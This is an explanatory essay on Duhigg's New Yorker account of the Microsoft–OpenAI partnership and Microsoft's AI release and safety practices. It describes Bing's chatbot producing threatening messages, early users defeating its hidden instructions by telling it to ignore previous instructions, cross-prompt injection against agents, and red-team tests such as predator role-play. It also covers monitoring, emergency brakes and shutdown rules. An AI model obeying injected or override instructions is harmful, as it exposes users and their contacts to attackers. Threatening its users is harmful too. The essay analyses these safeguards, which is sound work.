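# Charles Duhigg on Microsoft's incremental release of AI products as a safety method

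## Duhigg's article and the partnership it describes

On 1 December 2023 The New Yorker published "The Inside Story of Microsoft's Partnership with OpenAI", by the American business reporter Charles Duhigg. Microsoft had by then put billions of dollars into OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and was building OpenAI's models into the Bing search engine and into office software. Duhigg described how the two companies brought such products to the public, and the magazine presented their approach as a safety method. The core of the method is incremental release, in which a company first gives a product to a few users, watches what happens, adds safeguards, and then widens access. Microsoft combined this with testing before launch, responsible-AI staff who set rules for products and reviewed them, and the idea of the "copilot", an assistant that suggests or drafts while the user decides.

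The claim is plainest in the subtitle, which Duhigg reproduces on his website: the companies "had honed a protocol for releasing artificial intelligence ambitiously but safely" until OpenAI's board "exploded all their carefully laid plans". "Honed" implies that the procedure had improved with practice, and "safely" implies that it had worked. Magazine editors often write subtitles, so the words may not be Duhigg's own. The claim is still hard to support, because it is much easier to show that a company followed a procedure than that the procedure made its products safe.

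Duhigg came to the subject from business reporting. In the biography on his site, he lists a degree from Harvard Business School and a job as an analyst at a private equity firm before he turned to full-time journalism in 2003. At The New York Times, he led the team that won the 2013 Pulitzer Prize for explanatory journalism with "The iEconomy", a series on the global economy as seen through Apple, including the Chinese factories that make its devices. He is better known to the general public for *The Power of Habit*, a bestseller on the science of habits. His earlier New Yorker articles covered Amazon's power, the harm that venture capital can do, and the promoter of a fashionable investment vehicle, all under headlines unfriendly to their subjects. AI was a newer subject for him. The closest of the older articles he lists is a 2012 piece on how retailers use shopping data to work out, for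 example, that a customer is pregnant.

### What each company wanted

The partnership began in 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. It invested again in 2021, and in January 2023 the companies announced a much larger round, which TIME put at $10 billion. The newsletter NextDraft, in *An Open(AI) Marriage*, quoted Duhigg's own figure for the total, "a reported thirteen billion dollars", which leaves about $2 billion for the years between the 2019 and 2023 investments. According to Fortune (2023), at the time of the 2023 round OpenAI needed money and Microsoft's cloud computing to process huge volumes of data and run ever more complex models, while Microsoft wanted an inside edge on some of the most advanced AI systems as it competed with Alphabet, Amazon and Meta.

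Microsoft also gained some power over OpenAI's conduct. In its charter, a public statement of principles, OpenAI had promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any other safety-minded project that came close to building human-level AI first. Dario Amodei, then a senior OpenAI researcher and later a founder of the rival company Anthropic, wanted the first Microsoft deal to preserve that promise. As the deal was closing, he found a provision that let Microsoft block any merger by OpenAI. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," Amodei recalled, in a passage that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *OpenAI #16*. By this account, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, denied that the provision existed. Amodei read it aloud and eventually made another colleague confirm it to Altman directly. Altman says he does not remember the exchange. Amodei now runs a competitor, so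 he is not a neutral source. If his recollection is accurate, Microsoft held a veto over one of OpenAI's published safety commitments before the partners had released anything together.

Both sides therefore had commercial reasons to release products quickly, and Microsoft was open about its own. When its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced the new Bing on 7 February 2023, he said, "A race starts today." A release protocol had to withstand that pressure as well as address the technical difficulties.

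The close partnership Duhigg observed in 2023, in which one company built the models and the other decided how to release them to the public, has since loosened. In October 2025 the companies agreed to let OpenAI reorganise its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. OpenAI valued Microsoft's holding at about $135 billion, or roughly 27 percent. Microsoft was to keep exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology until the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. An amended agreement, which OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, ended that exclusivity but kept Microsoft as the primary cloud partner. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports that Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, and that OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a capped share of revenue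 through 2030, whether or not anyone reaches AGI.

### The technology and the people

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict which words are likely to come next. It responds to a question or an instruction by making such predictions over and over. Nobody writes the answers in advance, and the developers cannot list everything the model might produce. GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind the new Bing, is a language model. OpenAI announced it in March 2023, after Bing had begun using an early version.

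Three techniques for making such a model safer recur in accounts of Microsoft's work. In red-teaming, testers try to make a system produce harmful or unwanted output. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a model on people's judgements of its answers so that it gives more answers like the ones they prefer. A metaprompt is a set of hidden instructions that the developer writes and the software sends to the model with the user's text. RLHF changes the model itself and takes time, but a developer can rewrite a metaprompt without retraining anything, so metaprompts are well suited to fixing problems after a launch.

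Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, led the 2019 investment and was responsible for getting AI into products. Altman has called Scott "most of the reason why we've wanted to partner with Microsoft", according to TIME, which also described copilots for virtually any task as one of Scott's main priorities. GitHub Copilot, an assistant for programmers, already had more than a million users when TIME profiled Scott in 2023. Sarah Bird, Microsoft's head of responsible-AI engineering, was responsible for making the products fit for release by turning the company's rules for AI into tests and safeguards.

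### How a story about a partnership became news about a boardroom

Duhigg was finishing the article when, on 17 November 2023, the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft and OpenAI's staff pressed for his return, and he had his job back within five days. Helen Toner, a director who had voted to remove him, lost her seat on the board.

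The article came out two weeks after Altman's dismissal and opens with it. In the lines quoted by the newsletter NextDraft, an OpenAI executive calls to warn that the board will announce the firing within twenty minutes, and people at Microsoft later give the five-day crisis a profane nickname. NextDraft said the article was not really about the firing and recommended it for its account of a partnership that could affect how readers live and work.

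Few others read the article that way. Gizmodo's *The New Yorker has an rundown on the OpenAI drama* (2023) called it "basically a must-read" for anyone curious about the events at OpenAI. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* covered only its account of the quarrel between Altman and Toner. *Decoding Intentions*, a paper Toner co-wrote, criticised the "frantic corner-cutting" that the release of ChatGPT seemed to have set off, and praised Anthropic for holding back its own chatbot. Duhigg's unnamed source said that Altman then approached directors one by one to have Toner replaced, and misrepresented to some what others had said. Altman reportedly answered that he had been "ham-fisted" but not manipulative.

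The cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus also focused on the board. He called the article a "huge scoop", the first direct view of the directors' thinking since their opening statement, and contrasted it with theories then circulating that one director had a conflict of interest or that the board had blundered into a coup. He did not discuss Microsoft's safety procedures, although the passage of Toner's paper that set off the quarrel concerned the timing of AI releases, which was close to Duhigg's original subject.

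Gwern Branwen, a writer who follows language models closely, criticised the article in an online comment on the day of publication. Branwen accepted the news about the board as further confirmation of Altman's manoeuvres, but complained that the article presented almost only Microsoft's perspective, from Microsoft's sources. Branwen suspected that the magazine had rushed it out to be topical and that Duhigg had done less investigating than is normal for such a piece. Branwen also disputed the article's account of when Microsoft applied RLHF to the Bing chatbot.

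### What insider access is worth

The board story is the part of the article that is easiest to check against later testimony, and it has held up well. In May 2024 Toner said on the record that after the paper appeared, Altman "started lying to other board members" to try to push her off the board. Fortune (2024) asked OpenAI for comment and got none. Toner added that after years of such episodes, four directors had concluded that they could not believe what Altman told them. Duhigg's source had said much the same within two weeks of the events, when most public commentators were guessing at other motives. Toner's account is weaker corroboration than it appears, because the source had evidently been close to the board and may have been Toner or one of her allies. But a reporter without inside contacts would not have had the story in December 2023.

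Duhigg's access protected him less from one-sidedness on the release protocol, the subject he had set out to cover, than on the boardroom quarrel. The employees who design a safety procedure know best what tests they ran, but they are badly placed to judge whether the tests were enough, and they have careers and a product to defend. An outsider cannot rerun a private test or see which proposed safeguards a manager turned down. On the boardroom quarrel, Duhigg had a source who gave the directors' view as well as Altman's reply, so readers could compare them. If Branwen's description is right, the account of the release protocol included no such opponent, so the one-sidedness most affects the claim in the article's subtitle.

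The timing is a further reason to look for evidence from outside Microsoft before accepting the picture of careful engineers whose plans a reckless board had upset. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #12*, described the crisis as a "highly hostile information environment" in which the parties fought largely for control of the public narrative. Microsoft's largest AI investment had nearly collapsed, and that picture would have suited the company well. This doesn't show that anyone at Microsoft misled Duhigg.

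Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint safety committee, the Deployment Safety Board, which was meant to review the most capable models before release. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a later summary of an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, Altman told OpenAI's directors in the winter of 2022 that the committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. The subtitle of Duhigg's article blames the directors for blowing up a sound protocol. On Hagey's account, they distrusted Altman partly because they found he had misreported the decisions of the protocol's own reviewers. The committee may well have done its work properly in all three cases, but its reviews were of little use as a check if the directors relying on them were told the wrong results.

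The New Yorker returned to the crisis in 2026 with a much broader investigation of Altman's leadership. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz spoke with Altman and more than a hundred people closely connected to him, according to WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*. With that many sources, reporters can compare accounts from people with different interests, though this doesn't guarantee that the resulting account is true. Duhigg had far less opportunity to do this because the news broke when his article was nearly finished.

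### Duhigg on AI since 2023

Duhigg's list of articles contains no later piece on AI. He describes his current newsletter, *The Science of Better*, as being about what people can learn from science about becoming better. He has spoken about AI on podcasts, including Microsoft's own, WorkLab. In its episode *Charles Duhigg on How to Build New Habits for the AI Era*, released on 28 February 2024, he talked about forming good habits and stating clearly what one wants from a person or a machine. He made this appearance three months after the article was published, with a new book on conversation to promote, so it is weak evidence of how he reported the article, though a stricter reporter might have declined to appear on the show of a company he had just covered.

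The fullest record of his later thinking is a conversation with the computer scientist Rana el Kaliouby, Masters of Scale's *Why AI conversations are always one-sided*. Duhigg argues there that people who confide in a chatbot are using it as an efficient kind of diary. He says they feel safe because the machine cannot judge them, whereas trust between people depends on someone who could judge but chooses not to. He would not give ChatGPT his social security number, but he does not expect it to turn a complaint about a neighbour against him: "It means I trust the repository." He says he does not know whether a machine that answers well enough is conscious. He does not discuss how a company should decide that a chatbot is ready for users.

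## Incremental release and the copilot idea

The name for the method comes from Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), a document on responsible AI last updated in April of that year. In it, Microsoft called its "incremental release strategy" a core part of moving technology "safely from the labs into the world". The company admitted people from a waitlist and required them to sign in with a Microsoft account. It was changing the product every day in response to how they used and misused it, and planned to fix emerging problems before admitting more people.

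Incremental release protects people only if the company fixes the problems it finds before admitting more users, and if a bad finding can delay or stop the next stage. A waitlist alone is not a safety measure, because a company may use one to ration computing power or stir up interest. A product released in stages can have protections from the start. The new Bing had classifiers (programs that flag harmful text), a metaprompt, and links to the web pages behind its answers, and the limited preview was for finding the problems these had missed.

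OpenAI's "iterative deployment" is broader than incremental release, which gradually gives more people access to the same product. OpenAI releases a series of increasingly capable models over the years, so that it can learn from each one and the public has time to adapt. A company can do either without the other. OpenAI, for example, opened ChatGPT to the general public on its first day, with no limited preview.

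A bolder policy is to leave a safeguard out until users show that they need it. Duhigg's article gives the example of DALL-E 2, an OpenAI program that makes pictures from written descriptions. Microsoft's staff disagreed over its pictures of empty shelves, which some feared would upset people. Kevin Scott and Sarah Bird tested this fear by releasing a version of the program to a limited public. They followed social media, collected feedback from users, and concluded that the worry was unfounded. "You have to experiment in public," Scott told Duhigg. Duhigg compared the safeguard they had avoided building to Microsoft's old animated paper clip, which offered people help with a word processor they already knew how to use.

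This was a sensible way to decide about pictures of empty shelves. The worst likely outcome was mild distress, and the people affected could see the cause and easily complain. A filter would also have blocked harmless pictures. The policy works much less well where a single failure could do serious damage, or where the injured person never learns what went wrong. Scott's remark doesn't include this limit, but Microsoft designed filters for the new Bing to catch material on self-harm and violence without waiting for users to complain.

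### The copilot as a second safeguard

Incremental release limits how many people use a faulty product, while the copilot idea is supposed to limit how much a fault can harm each of them. In Sequoia Capital's *Microsoft CTO Kevin Scott on How Far Scaling Laws Will Extend*, a podcast interview from about 2024, Scott said that Microsoft had chosen the name "copilot" "relatively deliberately". He wanted the company's developers to think about how to help a person doing mental work, and to build technology that was "assistive, not substitutive".

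GitHub Copilot shows how this works at its best. The program suggests code, and the programmer reads it, runs it, and throws it away if it fails. A bad suggestion wastes a few minutes, but the programmer learns something about where the tool is weak, so their judgement should improve with practice.

The copilot idea protects people only if the harm would come after the user's decision and the user can recognise a bad suggestion. Microsoft called Bing a copilot for the web, but a threatening message from a chatbot has its effect as soon as someone reads it, so the user has nothing to approve or reject. Errors are also hard to recognise for people who are asking because they do not know the answer. Microsoft found in early evaluations that Bing's unsupported statements seemed more common in calculations, financial information, and exact dates and prices. It told users to check the sources and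 use their best judgement. Someone who looks up a share price can follow the link, but cannot tell from the answer alone that the figure is wrong.

Answers to health questions are even harder for users to judge. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* gives the example of a user who describes calf pain but does not mention a recent long-haul flight. The answer may be factually correct and still miss what matters, and the user cannot tell because they do not know the flight is relevant. Microsoft designed Copilot Health, which combines health questions with medical records and data from wearable devices, to ask follow-up questions in such cases. This is a good remedy, but it moves part of the judging from the user to the machine.

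Scott also had a commercial reason for keeping people in charge. He told Sequoia Capital that the more general a copilot is, the harder it is to have it act precisely on someone's behalf, particularly when that person will have to answer for its mistakes. A user who sees it make many errors will decide that it doesn't work and not try again "for a good long while". While the models made frequent mistakes, asking for the user's approval was therefore good for business as well as safety. As the models improve, the commercial reason weakens, even though the remaining mistakes may be serious.

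### The argument in five premises

The case for releasing products in this way can be set out as an argument with five premises:

1. Laboratory tests cannot foresee all the ways in which people will use a product.
2. People learn what the product can and cannot do by using it.
3. The harms that occur while few people have access are small and reversible.
4. The company notices the signs of those harms.
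5. The company widens access only after fixing what it found.

If all five are true, a limited preview makes the eventual product safer with modest harm to its first users, but each premise is open to dispute.

Scott argued that lab testing has limits in February 2023, after a New York Times columnist had an alarming conversation with Bing. Mollman (2023), in *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing*, quotes him as saying that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". "Impossible" is too strong, since testers can have long, strange conversations too. A company that calls every surprise unforeseeable also gives itself an excuse for testing too little. Still, Scott is right about the general problem. Albergotti (2023), in *The man who put Microsoft in the AI lead*, reports that Scott did not know what people would do with copilots. "Platform builders are pretty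 miserable at answering that question in general," Scott said. Microsoft expected users to have "millions of different kinds of conversations" with Bing, and no team can test them all in advance.

### Illustration: a failure in one conversation in 10,000

The following numbers are invented, except for one figure from Microsoft at the end. Suppose a chatbot fails badly in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, and the conversations are independent. The chance of seeing the failure at least once in *n* conversations is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ.

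| Conversations | Chance of at least one failure | Expected number of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 10% | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | about 63% | 1 |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | almost certain | 100 |

If a failure occurs about once in 10,000 conversations, a laboratory that runs 1,000 test conversations will probably miss it. A million conversations with the public will produce it about 100 times, so releasing the product reveals the failure but also exposes users to it.

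By the same arithmetic, if the company finds and repairs the fault after 100,000 conversations in a limited preview, about ten people will have encountered it. If the company had released the product to everyone at once and needed a million conversations to react, about a hundred would have. So incremental release is better than a full release of the same product on the same day.

It is less clear whether a limited preview is better than more testing. About 30,000 test conversations would give a 95 percent chance of seeing this failure, and a company can simulate that many by computer. But the calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use. If the failure occurs only in a kind of conversation that no tester thought of, more tests of the familiar kinds will never find it. This is the best reason for a limited preview, and it applies only to failures that the company could not have found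 through more thorough testing.

A limited preview can also be very large. When Microsoft ended Bing's waitlist in May 2023, it said customers had held more than half a billion chats in 90 days. At the invented failure rate, about 50,000 of those chats would have gone badly before the preview opened to everyone.

### What the preview costs, and what the company sees

People learn by using a tool, but they can learn to trust it too much. After fifty good answers, a user may reasonably stop checking and then miss an error in the fifty-first. Microsoft identified this danger, which it called over-reliance, in its 2023 document, and tried to reduce it with source links, explanations of the chatbot's limits, and notices that the user was dealing with AI. Such measures help most where users discover mistakes quickly, as in programming. A person who gets a wrong answer about a symptom may not discover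 the mistake for months, if at all. Microsoft says in its 2026 report that nearly one in five health-related conversations with Copilot involve someone assessing personal symptoms.

The claim that early harms are small and reversible fails to distinguish fixing a product from undoing harm to its users. Mike Volpi, a venture capitalist and friend of Scott's, told Albergotti that he had spoken to Scott soon after the Times article about Bing, and remembered his reaction as "ok, bad. We can fix it in a week." A company can change a chatbot in a week, but it cannot undo what a user did on the chatbot's advice. Releasing the product to fewer people reduces how many may be harmed, but not how badly each of them may be hurt.

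A defender of incremental release can reply that a company should do more before the first stage when the stakes are higher. Microsoft seems to have done so with Copilot Health. More than 250 licensed clinicians, along with members of the public, evaluated it, and in May 2026 the company opened it only to selected adults in the United States. The reply fails for products that a company cannot take back. One of Microsoft's recent models, Fara-7B, is open-weight, so anyone can download it and run it on their own machine. Microsoft can publish a better version, but it cannot withdraw the copies people already have.

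Harm is harder to notice here than it was with the empty shelves, which upset users could be expected to report. If only one affected user in a hundred reported the failure in the illustration above, a million conversations would produce about a hundred failures and one report. Companies can also search their own records, but those can be incomplete. According to Microsoft's 2026 report, outside researchers found that an attacker could use Copilot to open files without leaving a trace in the main audit log, the central record of what users and administrators do. A separate logging system had recorded the activity. Microsoft searched more than 90 million security logs, found no evidence that anyone had harmed customers in this way, and repaired the fault.

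Microsoft accepts that some risks will appear only after release. In its submission to the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, under the *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, it stresses the need to respond to unforeseen risks at any stage, "including post-deployment". This is a reason to keep monitoring a product after its preview ends, and it means that a preview without problems is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

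The promise to widen access only after fixing faults is the one most vulnerable to commercial pressure. When Microsoft opened Bing to everyone with a Microsoft account, it credited "tremendous customer adoption, engagement and feedback". Adoption and engagement measure popularity rather than safety. Microsoft also said that it had added safeguards based on what it saw in the preview, and it had earlier limited the length of chats after finding that very long ones went wrong. But the company did not say in the announcement what level of harm would have kept the waitlist in place, so an outsider cannot tell whether safety influenced the date.

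Microsoft still releases products in stages. It offered Copilot Cowork, an agent that carries out office tasks, through an early-access programme in late March 2026 and made it generally available in June. The company says this let it find real problems and confirm that safeguards worked before more people had access. In its account of the release, it does not mention any particular fault that early users exposed, or any result that would have postponed the June date. Microsoft could answer the objection by stating before a preview begins what results would delay the release, and publishing the actual results when the preview ends.

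### Agents that act without asking each time

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in several steps. Copilot Cowork, for example, can read messages, choose a time and send invitations. Microsoft requires the user to approve every action that sends or changes content, unless the user already gave permission in the original instructions. This exception matters because a user who tells an agent to deal with the week's routine correspondence is approving only a plan, before there are any finished emails to judge.

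Attackers can exploit that gap. In a cross-prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read, hoping it will obey them as if they came from the user. Microsoft says Cowork treats outside material with caution, warns the user about suspected attacks, and can access only what the user can. These limits help, but an employee's access often includes confidential files and the ability to write to customers. Agents also weaken the protection that a small preview offers. If a hundred people try an agent that sends email, its mistakes can affect everyone they correspond with, even though those people never signed up to try it.

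In September 2026, Microsoft's AI division turned to another safety method, publishing a 37-page draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for the company's own models. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that it is meant to guide model development in 2027 and beyond. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) gives the main rules. Human control ranks above capability, autonomy and finishing the task. A model must accept shutdown, and it must fail at a task rather than work around a restriction. These rules would keep humans in charge, as in the copilot idea, even when nobody approves each step. However, Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so it was not evidence that models would follow the rules.

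In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Satya Nadella (2026) argued that companies should treat advanced models as they treat powerful employees, who may make mistakes or come under an attacker's control. Engineers can trace a fault in ordinary software to a particular piece of code, but they cannot trace a model's behaviour to particular training data or settings. Companies nevertheless give these models sensitive data and let them take important actions. The original copilot idea relied on users to accept or reject what the AI produced, but Nadella wrote that, for these reasons, people cannot "simply accept or reject" what such a system recommends or does.

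Nadella would instead put the controls outside the model. The company would decide which files an agent may open and which actions it may take. Every significant action would leave a record that the model cannot alter, and no model would check its own work. Having one model monitor another is useful but insufficient, because the monitoring model may be just as hard to understand. Nadella also wants an "emergency brake" so that an authorised person can always stop a model mid-task, and he wants those affected by a failure to be told promptly.

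Nadella's approach to trust differs from the one behind incremental release. Under incremental release, more people get a product once it has behaved well in a limited preview. Nadella wants companies to assume from the start that a model is compromised, and to keep testing the whole system against failures and attacks. Past good behaviour does not prove that a model can be trusted, just as it does not for an employee. Microsoft stands to gain from this view because it offers customers tools for identifying and restricting agents, but the reasoning holds whoever supplies the tools. The brake is the weakest part of the plan, because it works only if someone notices the trouble in time, and stopping an agent does not recall the emails it has already sent.

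## Responsible-AI staff, red-teaming and safeguards before launch

Microsoft employees began testing GPT-4 in the summer of 2022, about six months before the public could try the new Bing. The testers came from several parts of the company. Aether (AI, Ethics and Effects in Engineering and Research), a research-led committee, dates from 2017. The Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules, followed in 2019, according to Microsoft's *Seven things to know about Responsible AI*, an interview with the office's head, Natasha Crampton. Sarah Bird's engineers build tests and safeguards, and Microsoft Research develops ways to measure harm. Microsoft's AI Red Team, formed in 2018, works independently of the product teams.

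For many of these people, responsible AI is only part of the job. In spring 2023 Crampton counted nearly 350 people working on it, 129 of them full-time, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft has a new way to keep ChatGPT ethical*. By the end of that year the total had passed 400, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024), and more than half worked on it full-time, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Boosts Responsible AI Team From 350 to 400 Personnel* (2024). The full-time staff had therefore grown by more than 70 while the whole group grew by about 60, so Microsoft had not just added part-time staff.

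The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, was unimpressed by Microsoft's responsible-AI staffing. Its *Who's Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft?* (2024) counts the responsible-AI staff as about 300 full-time jobs and compares that with an outside estimate of 7,133 AI employees. On those figures, at most about 4 percent of Microsoft's AI workforce was working on responsibility. The 300 is a guess, and nobody knows what the right share would be. The staff's authority matters more than its size, because ten testers who can stop a launch may protect users better than 400 who can only advise.

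### The closure of Ethics & Society

In March 2023, a month after Bing's launch, Microsoft shut down its Ethics & Society team. Seven members lost their jobs in a round of 10,000 layoffs. Critics feared that without a dedicated team the company would struggle to control products like its chatbot, which was already notorious. According to Digital Trends, Crampton replied that "a single team or a single discipline" could not have met the company's objectives. Microsoft had instead made senior people in each main business group responsible for the work and supported them with a network of "champions", as it did for privacy and security.

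This is a reasonable defence of the structure. Specialists inside a product group hear about a design while it is still easy to change, whereas a separate ethics team may hear too late. But they also work alongside managers who want to ship the product, which makes it harder to object. Crampton's argument also doesn't explain why Microsoft could not have kept the seven people as well. The company later centralised some authority again. According to Microsoft's *7 takeaways from a year of building generative AI responsibly*, as the company added copilots to more products, its responsible-AI experts brought the evaluation and approval of releases into one process so that every product would meet the same standard.

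### Who can stop a launch

Hanna Wallach, a Microsoft researcher who led research on harmful content for the Bing chatbot, says in Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers with Hanna Wallach* that if safeguards are not enough, there is "always the option to delay deployment" or to cancel it. She does not say who may make that decision. Microsoft has described its review bodies in more detail than anyone's power to refuse a launch.

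The most prominent of those bodies in 2023 was the Deployment Safety Board, a joint Microsoft–OpenAI committee. In a paper for the UK AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) said that the companies had set up the board's procedures in 2021 and agreed on the levels of capability that would trigger a review. A model that reached one of these levels had to go to the board before its first release, or before either company put it into a product. Staff documented the risks they had found, measured and reduced, and the board also examined what the model could do. It reviewed several models this way, including GPT-4.

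Microsoft did not give the thresholds in the paper, so outsiders cannot tell which models should have gone to the board. A capability threshold can also miss a modest model in a badly designed product. To cover this, Microsoft ran its own review after the board's, testing the model inside the finished product with all the safeguards in place. Both reviews work only if teams wait for them, and Microsoft reportedly tested a version of Bing in India before the board had approved it.

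Difficult cases can go to the Responsible AI Council, a group of senior executives. Its chairs are Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and Kevin Scott, who was also responsible for getting AI into products. Scott had the technical knowledge and rank to delay a launch, but also more reason than most to want it on time.

According to Microsoft's 2026 report, the staff behind Ask Microsoft, a chatbot that answers customers' questions on the company's websites, run automated safety and accuracy tests and halt deployment if the results fall below a set standard. A rule like this is harder to bend under pressure than a decision executives make by discussion, provided that nobody lowers the standard to meet a deadline.

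### From one bad answer to a rate

The Responsible AI Standard is Microsoft's internal rulebook for building AI products. The company wrote the first version in 2019 and published a revised one in 2022. The standard has three stages: identify possible harms, measure them, and mitigate them. Newer documents call these stages map, measure and manage, to match an American government framework.

For GPT-4, the work of identifying risks began with a quick evaluation by Aether, which Wallach says was not meant to be comprehensive. The researchers found that the model was far more fluent than its predecessor, GPT-3, and reasoned better. Old risks, including stereotyping and invented facts, remained or had grown, and there were new ones, such as very persuasive writing. In late summer, Microsoft and OpenAI red-teamed the model without any added safeguards. Testing a model this way shows what could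 reach users if every later safeguard failed.

Before the limited preview, Microsoft also ran many rounds of red-teaming on Bing itself. Other testers looked for faults without acting as attackers, since an innocent question can also get a harmful answer. Testers had to repeat prompts because a language model may answer the same prompt safely once and badly the next time.

Red-teaming finds individual examples of harmful behavior. If a tester gets a chatbot to insult an ethnic group, the company learns that this can happen, but not how often it happens or whether other groups fare worse. The company also can't tell from one example whether a fix has worked, since blocking that prompt may leave many similar ones open. For these reasons, Wallach told Microsoft Research that going straight from identification to mitigation "doesn't cut it".

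Her team measured harms in three steps. The researchers first defined each harm and wrote templates for questions likely to provoke it. One template asks how to convince a sister that dating a certain kind of person is wrong. By changing the words in the blanks, the team could aim the question at ethnicity or sexuality and test for contempt or a stereotype. Next, a second AI program played the user and held conversations with Bing based on the templates. Finally, GPT-4 labelled the conversations as harmful or harmless. It followed guidelines that the team had written for human experts and then revised until the model's labels largely agreed with the experts'. Microsoft could recalculate the share of harmful conversations whenever the product changed.

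Much of the effort went into definitions. For instance, a chatbot must not threaten violence, but it may describe a violent film. Wallach's team found that many existing tests lumped different harms together under words like "toxicity", and decided it was easier to start from scratch than to adapt them.

Agreement with human experts can be a misleading measure of a labelling model when harm is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of every 100,000 conversations are harmful, and that the model catches 90 of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. It agrees with the experts about 99 percent of the time, but it flags 1,089 conversations, so the company will think harm is nearly eleven times as common as it is. A model that labelled every conversation harmless would agree with the experts 99.9 percent of the time.

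Templates designed to provoke harmful answers reduce this problem because they make bad answers more common in the test than in ordinary use. The resulting rate therefore does not predict how often the public will meet a bad answer, and is most useful for comparing two versions of a product. The method also measures only the harms that someone has thought to define. Microsoft had measures for harmful content, unsupported statements and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a system's safeguards), but the trouble with very long chats became apparent only in the preview.

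Using GPT-4 as the judge had a further weakness, because Bing also ran on GPT-4. Nadella's later rule that no model should check its own work would count against this arrangement. The comparison with human labels was the main protection against blind spots shared by the chatbot and its judge.

Crampton says in Microsoft's interview that by November 2022 the team had worked out how to measure the main problems, such as invented facts, and could then reduce them over time. That left only about three months to act on the measurements before the public launch.

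### Safeguards in layers

Microsoft put several safeguards on top of the model. Classifiers checked search queries, users' messages and the chatbot's answers. If one flagged something, Bing could withhold the answer, change the subject or send the user to ordinary search results. The metaprompt, a set of instructions given to the model, was easier to defeat. Wallach says early users could evade it just by asking Bing to ignore its previous instructions.

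Developers combine safeguards in the hope that each will catch what the others miss. If two safeguards each miss one harmful request in ten, and their failures are unrelated, only one harmful request in a hundred gets past both. But if both miss the same requests because the same disguised wording fools them, one in ten still gets through. Attackers look for such wording, so the combined safeguards protect against them less well than the one-in-a-hundred figure implies.

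Hidden instructions can still work very well when users are not trying to defeat them. Microsoft tested whether Phi-4, a small model that accepts speech, would guess sensitive facts about people from their voices, such as their personality or where they came from. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) reports that it did so in 27 percent of test prompts, but in only 0.4 percent when the testers added an instruction not to.

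### The child-safety case

Passages of Duhigg's article quoted in online commentary describe a serious failure that red-teaming caught. Microsoft's testers tried to get GPT-4 to explain how to make a bomb, plan a bank robbery, or write poetry in praise of Stalin. One told it to play a sexual predator grooming a twelve-year-old, and it did so alarmingly well. Bird ordered a series of new safeguards.

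A developer can have the model refuse that role-play, since almost nobody has a good reason to ask for it. Ordinary questions about children and sex are much harder to handle. A parent may want to know how to teach a twelve-year-old about condoms, and an abuser may ask something that differs by only a few words. The software cannot verify who is asking, and an abuser can claim to be a parent. A strict filter therefore turns away parents, teachers and worried children, but loosening it may help someone who intends abuse.

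According to Duhigg, Microsoft used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for these borderline cases, though Branwen disputed his timing. Hundreds of workers around the world asked the model questions, some of them close to inappropriate, and chose the better of two slightly different answers to each. After hundreds of thousands of such choices, the model had learned to answer the question about condoms cautiously, with more theory than practical detail.

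RLHF suits this problem because people can often tell which of two answers is better even when they cannot write a rule for doing so. But the model also learns the workers' mistakes, and it may behave differently when a question is worded in a way they never tried. The episode is good evidence that Microsoft's red-teamers could find a serious fault and get a senior engineer to act on it. To know how well the repair worked, one would need the failure rates before and after it, which Wallach's kind of measurement is meant to provide.

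Microsoft faced a similar choice with MAI-Image-1, a 2025 program that makes pictures from written descriptions. Testers noticed that it sometimes added children the user had not mentioned, for example to a scene of people jumping on a trampoline. The team adjusted the filter to make such pictures less common. In its 2026 report, Microsoft admits that the change also blocked some harmless pictures, and says that the danger to children justified this. Wrongly blocking a picture does the user very little harm, but the same strictness would be harder to defend in a chatbot, because refusing to answer a frightened child does more damage.

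### Testing thousands of releases

Microsoft's experts advised on more than 1,300 generative-AI releases in 2024 and nearly 2,500 between July 2025 and June 2026, or about ten every working day. The AI Red Team carried out 67 operations in 2024 and more than 100 in 2025, so it can examine only a small share of the releases itself. Product teams do much of the red-teaming, using tools and guidance from the Red Team.

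Saving the experts for the most dangerous products makes sense, but it relies heavily on the company sorting products correctly. Employees answer a few factual questions about a product, and software uses the answers to assign its requirements. If an employee misunderstands a question, a risky product may get a light review. Microsoft says it has added quality checks to catch such mistakes.

Microsoft gives a product a "Sensitive Uses" review if its use or foreseeable misuse could seriously affect someone's legal status or opportunities in life, injure them physically or psychologically, or restrict their human rights. It conducted more than 450 of these reviews in the year to June 2026. That is a lot of reviewing, but the number of launches that staff delayed or refused would be better evidence of whether the reviews affect what Microsoft releases.

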